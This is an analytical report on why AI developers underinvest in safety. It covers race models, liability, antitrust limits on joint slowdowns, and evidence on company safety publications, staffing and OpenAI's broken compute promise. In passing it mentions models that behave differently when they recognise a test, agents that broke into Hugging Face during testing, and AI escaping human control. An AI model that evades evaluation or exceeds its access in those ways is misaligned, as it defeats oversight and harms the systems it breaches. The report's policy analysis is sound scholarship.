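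A developer can also suffer from a rival's mistakes. A serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic, according to the filing quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This risk gives Anthropic a reason to share safety methods with competitors, but it also means a careless developer bears only part of the reputational damage it causes. Trout compares this to the Three Mile Island accident, after which the whole nuclear industry suffered.

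Reputation does little to solve the judgment-proof problem. A company's reputation is part of its market value, so the $800 billion in Ball's example already includes it. Bad publicity can make a company lose that value without a lawsuit, but it can't make the owners lose more than the company is worth.

Recruitment is another incentive, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and some choose an employer for its attitude to safety. The State of AI describes a researcher named Coxon who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation. He found the safety work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors were advancing. Researchers like him can press a company to do work that customers don't notice, including basic research, and can threaten to leave if it doesn't, though their influence depends on having somewhere better to go.

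The people who run AI companies would also be among the victims of a global catastrophe, and some of their staff take the danger seriously, so an account of what motivates them should include more than the share price. In September 2026, one Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

Yet developers' fear for their own lives doesn't give them enough reason to protect everyone else. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, notes in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that people who destroy the world also kill themselves, but the loss they feel is smaller than the loss of eight billion people and all future generations. For example, a founder who values his own survival at $1 billion would pay about $1 million to remove a 0.1% chance of extinction. If everyone else on Earth would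 pay one dollar for the same reduction, the total would be about $8 billion. Weil also points out that nobody could sue after an extinction, so ordinary liability can't make up the difference.

A founder who cares deeply about other people may still build a dangerous AI system. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that the personal benefits can outweigh the personal risk, and that restraint seems less worthwhile if someone else would build the system anyway. Trout adds that founders in a young industry tend to be overconfident. When several companies can each take a dangerous step alone, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to act, so developers' own fear gives the public little protection in that case.

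### How medicines and aviation differ

Medicine and aviation also involve products that can kill people, and in both industries companies bear more of the cost of preventing harm. In the United States, a company can't sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the evidence that it is safe and effective. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, wants a similar approach to AI. *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?* sets out his argument and explains that the company has to run clinical trials and report what they reveal, so the FDA doesn't need to list every possible side effect in advance.

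Approval rules of this kind also work on a company that couldn't pay for a disaster, because the company has to take precautions before it can earn anything. Patents help drug companies recover the cost of research by letting them charge for discoveries that competitors could otherwise copy.

Aviation combines approval with liability and insurance. Regulators certify aircraft designs, and after a crash, investigators can often establish which part or decision was at fault. Victims' families can sue the airline or manufacturer, and insurers have a reason to charge careless companies more. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurance as one of America's most effective safety regulators for new technologies since the steam engine.

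AI is harder to approve than a medicine because researchers can't yet measure its safety in the same way. A clinical trial tests a particular medicine in patients with a particular condition, whereas people use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer didn't anticipate. Bengio and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, where products often have to meet numerical reliability standards. AI developers can't give comparable assurances, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. An AI regulator could demand evidence of safety, but a model that passed might still be dangerous.

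Approval before sale would also not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because it happened during testing. Drug regulators oversee experiments on people as well as sales, so the closer equivalent would be a rule about how developers conduct dangerous tests.

Insurers struggle to price AI risk for a related reason. They have long records of plane crashes but little evidence about AI catastrophes, according to Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*. AI losses may also arrive together, because a few models support products in healthcare, finance and education, and a single fault could bring claims from all of those industries. By contrast, an insurer can pay for one plane crash with the premiums from thousands of safe flights.

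## How competition changes spending on safety

A developer that would pay to prevent a catastrophe may still cut its precautions when a rival is close behind. If it spends three more months on testing and the rival doesn't, the rival may win the market and the world may be no safer. Economists and computer scientists have built several mathematical models of this problem. The models conflict on important points, including whether an extra competitor always adds danger, and most of their numbers are illustrative. They are most useful for working out which facts about the industry would make a binding rule necessary.

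### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

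A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team's payoff depends on its "enmity" toward rivals. At an enmity of 0, the team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone else's capability, enmity is 1, and the leading team is 0.3 ahead. The leader can't keep its safety at 0.5, because the second team could overtake it by dropping its own safety to just under 0.2, and a chance of success of nearly 20% is better than certain defeat. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3. The second team could now win only by giving up all precautions, which would gain it nothing. In general, the leader chooses

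s = Δ/e

where s is its safety (at most 1), Δ is its lead and e is enmity. The risk of disaster in this example is 70%. If enmity fell to 0.5, the leader could afford a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would be 40%. A developer may therefore become less careful as a rival catches up, even though its opinion of the danger hasn't changed.

More teams usually mean smaller leads. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average disaster risk of 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The two-team risk falls to 50% if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own.

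Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about rivals makes an AI race more dangerous. But *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, and take less care over safety only if they learn that they are close. A rule requiring developers to disclose their progress could therefore reduce competition in some races but intensify it when developers are close.

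### Speed and safety from the same budget

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study how firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI means AI that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Shifting resources from safety to speed brings AGI sooner and raises a firm's chance of building it first, but it also raises the risk of "doom".

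A catastrophe would hurt every firm, but the firm that builds AGI first would get most of the benefit. A firm that moves money from safety to speed therefore improves its own chance of winning while sharing the added danger with everyone else. When the same pool of resources is divided among more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous, even though the industry's total spending has not fallen.

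If few enough firms compete, each can expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

An example with invented numbers shows how joining a dangerous race can be rational. Two rivals are already racing to build AGI, and there is a 50% chance that the first AGI causes a catastrophe. A successful AGI would be worth $1 trillion to its owner, while the owners of every firm would count a catastrophe as a $2 trillion loss. Even a firm certain to win would therefore expect to lose $500 billion. But a third firm that stays out expects to lose $1 trillion, because a catastrophe would harm it too.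 If it joins and has a one-in-three chance of winning, it expects to lose about $833 billion. Joining remains the better choice even if it raises the risk of catastrophe to 52%, although all three firms would prefer that nobody raced.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes similar conditions as a "suicide region", and finds that a worse catastrophe enlarges the region instead of deterring the race. In the example above, a larger shared loss deters the third firm only as far as its own entry makes the loss more likely. Liability works differently because a firm can avoid it by not releasing a dangerous system. The paper finds that well-designed private liability can discourage unsafe releases, though a company that can't pay for the damage would still have too weak an incentive to avoid them.

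In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' analysis, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the critical market size. The risk of doom falls when there are few competitors, because firms can use the extra resources to improve safety alongside capability, but rises when there are many. Restricting access to computing power could therefore make a concentrated industry more dangerous and a crowded one safer.

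Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can help in some circumstances:

- **Consolidation** reduces the pressure to be first. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and progress.
- **Commitment devices** let a firm convince its rivals that it will move slowly and invest in safety. The rivals then have less reason to hurry, and every firm can end up better off.
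- **Cautious public entry** means a government-backed AGI project that puts safety ahead of speed. It offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private competitors to take more care.

Each policy has an obvious problem. Consolidation would give a few companies more market power, and Dziuda accepts that competition often benefits consumers. A commitment works only if rivals believe it, which is hard when they can't check what the company is doing. A public project helps only if the government doesn't rush once it sees itself as a competitor.

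### Whether every extra competitor adds risk

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three economists, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. It assumes that every developer brings a product to market and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the product more competitive, and the least restricted product determines everyone's risk of catastrophe.

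The benefit of loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. It falls because a small improvement rarely changes who wins when there are many rivals. Competition is therefore most dangerous between two developers, at least when the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe.

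When developers race each other, the most reckless one limits how cautious the others can be. A firm with tighter restrictions than its rival lowers its own chance of winning without reducing the overall risk, so it loosens its restrictions to match. If this describes the AI industry, voluntary commitments from the most careful companies achieve very little, and a rule has to bind even the company that least wants it to be effective.

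*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) mostly supports the view that more competitors mean more risk. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. In the model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five.

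These probabilities assume that three developers going at full speed face a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from forecasters. Gan also assumes that the industry's total hazard at any given speed stays the same however many developers there are. If each new developer adds hazard of its own, individual developers may slow down as the field grows, though total risk still rises in the cases he calculates, with up to five developers.

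Merging AI companies might not reduce risk. A merger that left two developers would reduce it in Gan's model but could increase it in Polborn's. The models are stronger evidence that competition can weaken caution than that any particular number of companies is safest.

### When a rule improves the outcome

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when developers need a rule to make them careful. In its simulations, 100 developers meet in pairs and race through a series of steps towards a large prize. Careful developers pay for precautions at every step. Reckless ones skip precautions and go s times as fast, but have a probability p of a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Developers tend to copy strategies that earn more. Some use a conditional strategy, starting carefully and then copying their opponent's previous move.

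In a short race, the final prize matters far more than income along the way. Two careful developers share it, so let each one's reward be 1 per unit of time. Two reckless developers finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so each expects s(1 − p). Both are better off being careful if this is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s

If skipping safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, a pair of competing developers is better off overall being cautious when the risk of disaster is above 1/3. If it makes development three times as fast, the threshold rises to 2/3, because faster progress makes up for a higher risk of disaster.

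Each developer also has to consider what happens when the two make different choices. A reckless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize, so it expects 2s(1 − p) and leaves its opponent with almost nothing. Adding up one race against each kind of opponent, the reckless developer earns 3s(1 − p), while the careful developer earns 1. Caution spreads through the population only if

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

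This threshold is about 0.78 when s is 1.5 and about 0.89 when s is 3. At a speed advantage of 1.5, regulation helps when the risk is between 33% and 78%. For example, at 50%, two careful developers earn 1 each and two reckless ones earn 0.75 each, but a developer that abandons caution while its rival stays careful earns 1.5. Developers are careful without regulation when the risk is above 78%, and when it is below 33%, a rule would lose more by slowing progress than it would gain by avoiding disasters.

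The lower threshold is far too high for disasters that harm the public, because Han and colleagues count only losses to the developers in the race. If every disaster also caused outsiders losses worth nine times what the developer stood to win, the lower threshold would fall from 33% to about 3% by the same calculation. The upper threshold would stay at 78%, because the additional harm wouldn't fall on developers. Regulation would therefore help over a much wider range of risks.

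In a long race, the prize is far off, so income from each step matters more, and careful and conditional strategies take over. Han and colleagues find that some long races would even benefit from more risk-taking. A regulator would find it hard to apply these results directly because nobody has reliable measurements of p, s or the time remaining. But they are a good reason to judge a rule by the particular danger it addresses.

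### Releasing too early or letting a rival go first

Competition also affects when a company releases a finished system. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, studies two firms that can release their AI now or test it privately and release it later. A release reveals whether the AI is safe, and an early entrant keeps more than half of the market if its rival arrives later with a safe product.

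Here is an example using their assumptions. A safe product earns $1 billion in each of two periods if its owner has the market to itself. There is a 30% chance that the product is unsafe, in which case releasing it costs the firm $2.5 billion in liability. An immediate release loses an average of $50 million in the first period:

0.7 × $1 billion − 0.3 × $2.5 billion = −$50 million

If private testing were perfect, the firms would earn the most in total by waiting. But suppose the first to release would keep 70% of the second-period market instead of 50%, and there is a 59.5% chance that both products are safe. Going first would be worth an extra $119 million in the second period (0.2 × 0.595 × $1 billion). This exceeds the $50 million loss, so each firm would release without waiting for the test.

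Higher liability doesn't always stop firms from releasing immediately. At a liability of $3 billion, a firm that goes first alone loses $200 million in the first period, which is more than the $119 million gain. But if it expects its rival to release immediately, the two will split the market and each will lose only $100 million, so releasing becomes worthwhile again. Both firms would wait if each trusted the other to wait. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

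Competition can also lead firms to release too late. When private testing is poor and two firms' systems are likely to share the same faults, each firm may wait for the other to experiment on the public, and both may delay a product that would have been worth releasing. Similarity between the systems makes it more likely that both are safe, which raises the reward for going first, but it also lets a firm learn more from a rival's release.

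Setting liability at the right level can align a single firm's interests with the public's. In Choi and colleagues' analysis, liability should equal the total harm divided by one plus the ratio of consumers' benefit to the firm's profit. If a disaster would do $20 billion of harm and consumers gain as much as the firm does, the right liability is $10 billion. When two firms compete, even this amount may not prevent an early release, because each firm still wants to release first. Choi and colleagues think direct regulation based on risk may be justified in such cases.

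Their analysis assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and prevent further harm. This is realistic for a faulty chatbot, but not for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded or an AI system that has escaped human control. For these systems, learning from a public release is much less valuable, and society has more reason to wait.

### How much winning matters, and what caution costs

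Most race models assume that the winner gains far more than everyone else. Choi and colleagues give several reasons an early lead in AI might last: users' prompts and corrections help a company improve its model, a company with a better internal model can use it to speed up its own research, and customers become reluctant to leave an assistant that has learned their habits. They also cite work suggesting that user data may give less of an advantage when learning soon reaches its limits. RAND, an American research institute, warns against mistaking a temporary lead for a lasting one, though its analysis is about national economies, not companies.

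Gan varies this assumption directly. In his main scenario, each year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two equal rivals therefore has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, which is far from winner-takes-all. The results change considerably with the importance of arriving early:

| Three developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
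|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving early matters twice as much | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Main scenario | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Arriving early doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all, chosen to maximise joint profit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Rivalry can be dangerous even without a single winner, but making the prize depend less on speed could greatly reduce the danger. The size of the effect is uncertain because Gan set the strength of the contest so that developers would spend half of their computing power on capability research. When he lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a much smaller improvement.

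The other main assumption is that safety work slows developers down. This is often true of testing before release, and of research that uses chips a developer could have used to train a stronger model. The assumption is much less true of commercial alignment, and rivalry among business customers can even raise safety spending, as described earlier. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar argument in September 2026, saying that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers won't buy a dangerous product.

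Carelessness can also slow a developer down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training and slowed its wider development, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A developer that expects such setbacks has a selfish reason to take precautions, though that reason is weaker when the harm is rare or hard to trace. The race models are therefore more convincing for public-interest safety work than for everyday reliability.

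Requiring more safety work may not remove the pressure to go fast. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the developers didn't respond by raising the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The White House accord described earlier has the same limitation, because it covers controls and audits but not speed.

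### Slowing down together

Developers might restrain themselves without a regulator if each expects the others to respond to what it does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. In their model, safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. If the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

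The firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing isn't stable and they can pace themselves, with the leader pausing while safety knowledge catches up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety progress and more patient firms make restraint more likely.

The risk of disaster may have to be high before competing firms slow down. For example, two equal firms' profits might grow by 20% a year if both raced and by 10% if both kept pace with safety. If the risk is constant once they get ahead of safety, racing is more profitable for both unless the chance of disaster is above about 10% a year. At 5%, two selfish firms would race, though the public would almost certainly want them to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so firms would be more willing to slow down if executives also cared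 about everyone else.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Developers often have internal models that are more advanced than the ones they sell. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival reacts, and the more tempting it is to break an understanding to hold back. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases danger, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves. A rule requiring developers to reveal their internal capabilities could therefore help them slow down voluntarily, if they have time to respond.

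Gan is more pessimistic about restraint by a single company. In his main scenario, when one developer cuts its capability research to the level a common rule would set, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if the rule binds all three. Small acts of restraint may have no effect on rivals, or may encourage them to speed up if the prize for winning isn't large enough. This qualifies Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result that rivals slow down when one firm commits to caution.

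A shared pledge has a related weakness in Gan's model, because each developer would gain by breaking it. Developers in the model choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't punish a rival that cheats. Real companies can if they detect the cheating, and in that case Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful results are relevant.

Gan also finds that developers would slow to the common pace if each immediately published all its discoveries about capability, because none could then get ahead. In practice, companies would keep some research private, and publication would also help foreign rivals, whom his model leaves out.

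### What competition law allows

An agreement between competitors to slow down may be illegal even if it makes everyone safer. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of rivals that agree to reduce output. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei asked for a waiver that would let frontier developers discuss joint limits on their pace.

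American officials have mostly welcomed cooperation on safety while resisting an antitrust exemption for it. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was flexible enough and offered to meet developers with specific concerns.

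The law allows a good deal of useful cooperation. In 2014 the two agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising competition concerns. By analogy, AI developers could probably warn each other about a dangerous flaw, report an incident or share a defensive technique. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, also lists joint testing and shared computing power for safety work as possibilities. Such cooperation could reduce the underfunding of shared research discussed earlier.

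Under competition law, agreements about release dates, training investment or the pace of development are riskier than agreements to share safety methods, even though joint restraint would ease a race. Each company can decide to slow down by itself, but a joint decision looks more like a cartel restricting output. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and standard-setting, but Holland & Knight thinks it would only partly protect a pacing agreement.

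There are good reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. Clubic describes how European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI developers could similarly agree on a low standard of safety and stop competing to exceed it. An agreement could also shut out a new company that had found a faster and equally safe approach.

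Lawyers disagree about whether courts would uphold a genuine safety agreement. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and competition in the long run. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) doubts that agencies or courts are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. The contributor cites a Supreme Court case that engineers lost after arguing that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

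Most of the antitrust experts the Chamber consulted opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help, such as the Justice Department stating in a letter whether it would challenge a particular plan. Companies have had less guidance since December 2024, when the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, reports that the agencies had not replaced them by July 2026.

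Guidance wouldn't remove the legal risk, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's appeal, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged pact to slow development. One expert the Chamber consulted argued that the government should regulate frontier AI directly instead of exempting its developers from competition law. A legal limit could restrain every developer it covers without requiring them to make an agreement with each other.

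## What companies have spent and promised without binding rules

If competition weakens safety work, the effects should show up in companies' budgets and in which promises they keep. Companies make their promises public but mostly keep their budgets private. When asked how many people work in their technical safety teams in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named the teams but gave no numbers. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered "10+". Outsiders therefore have to estimate companies' efforts from their publications, their staff and what insiders say about computing power.

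### What companies publish

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) examined 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, using one of Google's AI models to judge from the titles which were about safety. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

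A falling share doesn't necessarily mean less safety work. If 10 of a company's 15 papers are about safety one year and 15 of 30 the next, the share drops from 67% to 50% even though the number of safety papers has grown by half. The author thinks something similar may have happened at Anthropic, where the teams behind products such as the programming tool Claude Code have become more vocal. The sample is also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, so in an average year a single post changes the share by about 17 percentage points. The author thinks the method's biggest fault is that it gives every publication the same weight, whether it took a week or a year.

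Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a much larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, they classed 1,178 of these as research on safety or reliability. They divided credit for joint papers by share of authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

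Few if any laws required this research, so the result is strong evidence against the claim that companies do almost no safety work unless forced. It is much weaker evidence that they do enough. Universities don't sell AI models to millions of people, so matching them isn't a demanding standard, and a share of papers doesn't measure how much risk remains.

The choice of subjects is more revealing. The companies' most influential safety research is about alignment, which here means the training that shapes a model's behaviour, and about testing, most of it before release. Research on bias now comes mainly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and with problems that appear once people are using a product. Papers that matched made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The gap varies a great deal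 by subject:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |

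Companies nearly match universities in work on accuracy, which customers pay for, but fall furthest behind on misinformation, which often harms people who never bought the product. This is roughly what we would expect if companies favour commercial alignment over public-interest safety work. None of the papers on persuasion and similar behaviour covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots, although families have sued over both.

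The numbers are too small to be strong evidence on their own. Ten more company papers on misinformation would more than double the total, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. Universities have medical schools, which may explain the gap in medicine better than commercial motives do. Companies also do safety work they never publish, such as improving their products' filters. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in the whole sample, though companies use both every day.

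Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps partly on commercial incentives and partly on a philosophy, influential among AI researchers, that gives unlikely catastrophes priority over everyday harms. Guest and colleagues expected companies to neglect dangers such as deception and power-seeking because customers don't ask for that research, but Strauss and colleagues complain that companies give speculative dangers of this sort too much attention. What a company studies evidently depends on its researchers' convictions as well as its customers' wishes.

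Publication counts may also become less useful. The number of public papers appears to have fallen between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back research for competitive reasons. If so, a company could do more safety work each year while its rivals and the public learn less from it.

### How many people work on safety

In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of safety staff at leading AI companies. According to Mentat's summary of the column, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them, and xAI had two or three.

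The percentage depends heavily on who counts as safety staff. If another 500 engineers at the four companies spent most of their time making products follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, counting them would raise it from 3.4% to about 8%. The percentage also depends on how many other people a company employs. Soon after the column appeared, journalists reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce within the year. If it did so mainly by hiring salespeople, its percentage of safety staff would fall by almost half even if no one left a safety team.

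Headcounts also leave out computing power and may matter less as AI does more of the research. OpenAI listed "Automating Alignment" among its safety projects in the Future of Life Institute's survey. A small team with thousands of chips and capable AI assistants could achieve more than a large team without them.

The difference between companies is better evidence than the total. By the same count, OpenAI has dozens of times as many safety staff as xAI, a gap too large for any plausible error in classifying people to explain. The Institute's reviewers also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Competition clearly hasn't pushed every developer down to the same level, so leadership, reputation and the staff's own concerns must make some difference. But they give the public little protection from a company that lacks them.

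Some of the money for safety comes from outside the companies' research budgets. OpenAI told the Institute that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had committed in March 2026 to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. A core aim is "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. The commitment also covers health and curing disease, and OpenAI didn't tell the Institute how the Foundation would divide the money, so the full $1 billion can't be counted as safety spending.

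### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to this. Senior managers also routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved them to other work.

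Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz later reported the size of the shortfall in the New Yorker, in a passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it actually got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. When Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic.

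OpenAI didn't comment on Kahn's article. It told the New Yorker that it disputed the researchers' belief that it was saving better hardware for profitable work, but this doesn't address the claim about the 1–2%. When Leike resigned and accused the company of neglecting safety for "shiny products", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that safety work needed to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasised rigorous testing of models under development over theories about controlling future ones. In 2026 Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", Tech Brew reports.

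The 20% OpenAI promised isn't directly comparable to the 1–2%, because the promise covered computing power the company had secured by July 2023, whereas the later figure is a share of its total. If that total had doubled in the meantime, the team would have received 2–4% of the original amount. This is still far below 20%, but OpenAI never explained how it would spread the 20% over four years. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If it meant the last of these, OpenAI was on schedule until it disbanded the team.

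A promise this vague is almost impossible to enforce, even for employees who joined or stayed because of it. Leike called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool". A regulator or court would have had to decide what the 20% meant before it could judge whether OpenAI had complied.

The episode is strong evidence that a prominent safety promise can fail within a year. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI did too little safety work overall, because other teams also worked on safety and members of the disbanded team who didn't resign stayed at the company. The cause is uncertain. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had struggled to get chips from the start. Both accounts are consistent with commercial pressure, but internal politics may have mattered as much, since the team lost its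 most influential advocate when Sutskever stopped coming to work.

### How outside experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, wants its Index to create reputational pressure that offsets the rewards for putting profit first. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards in the areas they knew best, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the results across areas.

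"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping very advanced AI under control, its monitoring of its own systems, and its technical safety research and support for outside researchers. It was the weakest area across the industry:

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
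| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | D | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | No |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose, but this doesn't prove that practices got worse. The Institute added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, and both gave reviewers new reasons to mark companies down. It also added a reviewer to the panel. xAI answered the survey for the previous edition but not for this one, which may partly explain why its grade fell.

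The grades depend mainly on what companies disclose. The Institute couldn't verify their claims or assess important work that companies keep secret, such as spending on protecting models from theft. One indicator rewards companies for taking part in the Institute's survey, and another for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that several panel members are prominent advocates who share the Institute's concerns about advanced AI.

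Mistral, a French company that publishes open-weight models, told Axios that the method penalises its approach, because its customers can build in the safety controls they need. The objection is reasonable for some of the indicators, such as those about monitoring. But it doesn't address customers who want to remove the controls, or explain why Mistral has no published safety framework.

The Index therefore measures what companies can demonstrate to worried experts better than it measures how safe their models are. Its low grades for existential safety still support the claim that companies do too little, at least by those experts' standards. These grades seem to conflict with Strauss and colleagues' complaint that companies pay too much attention to catastrophic risks, but a company can publish many papers about a danger without having an adequate plan for it, and one reviewer noted that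 detecting a danger is different from preventing it.

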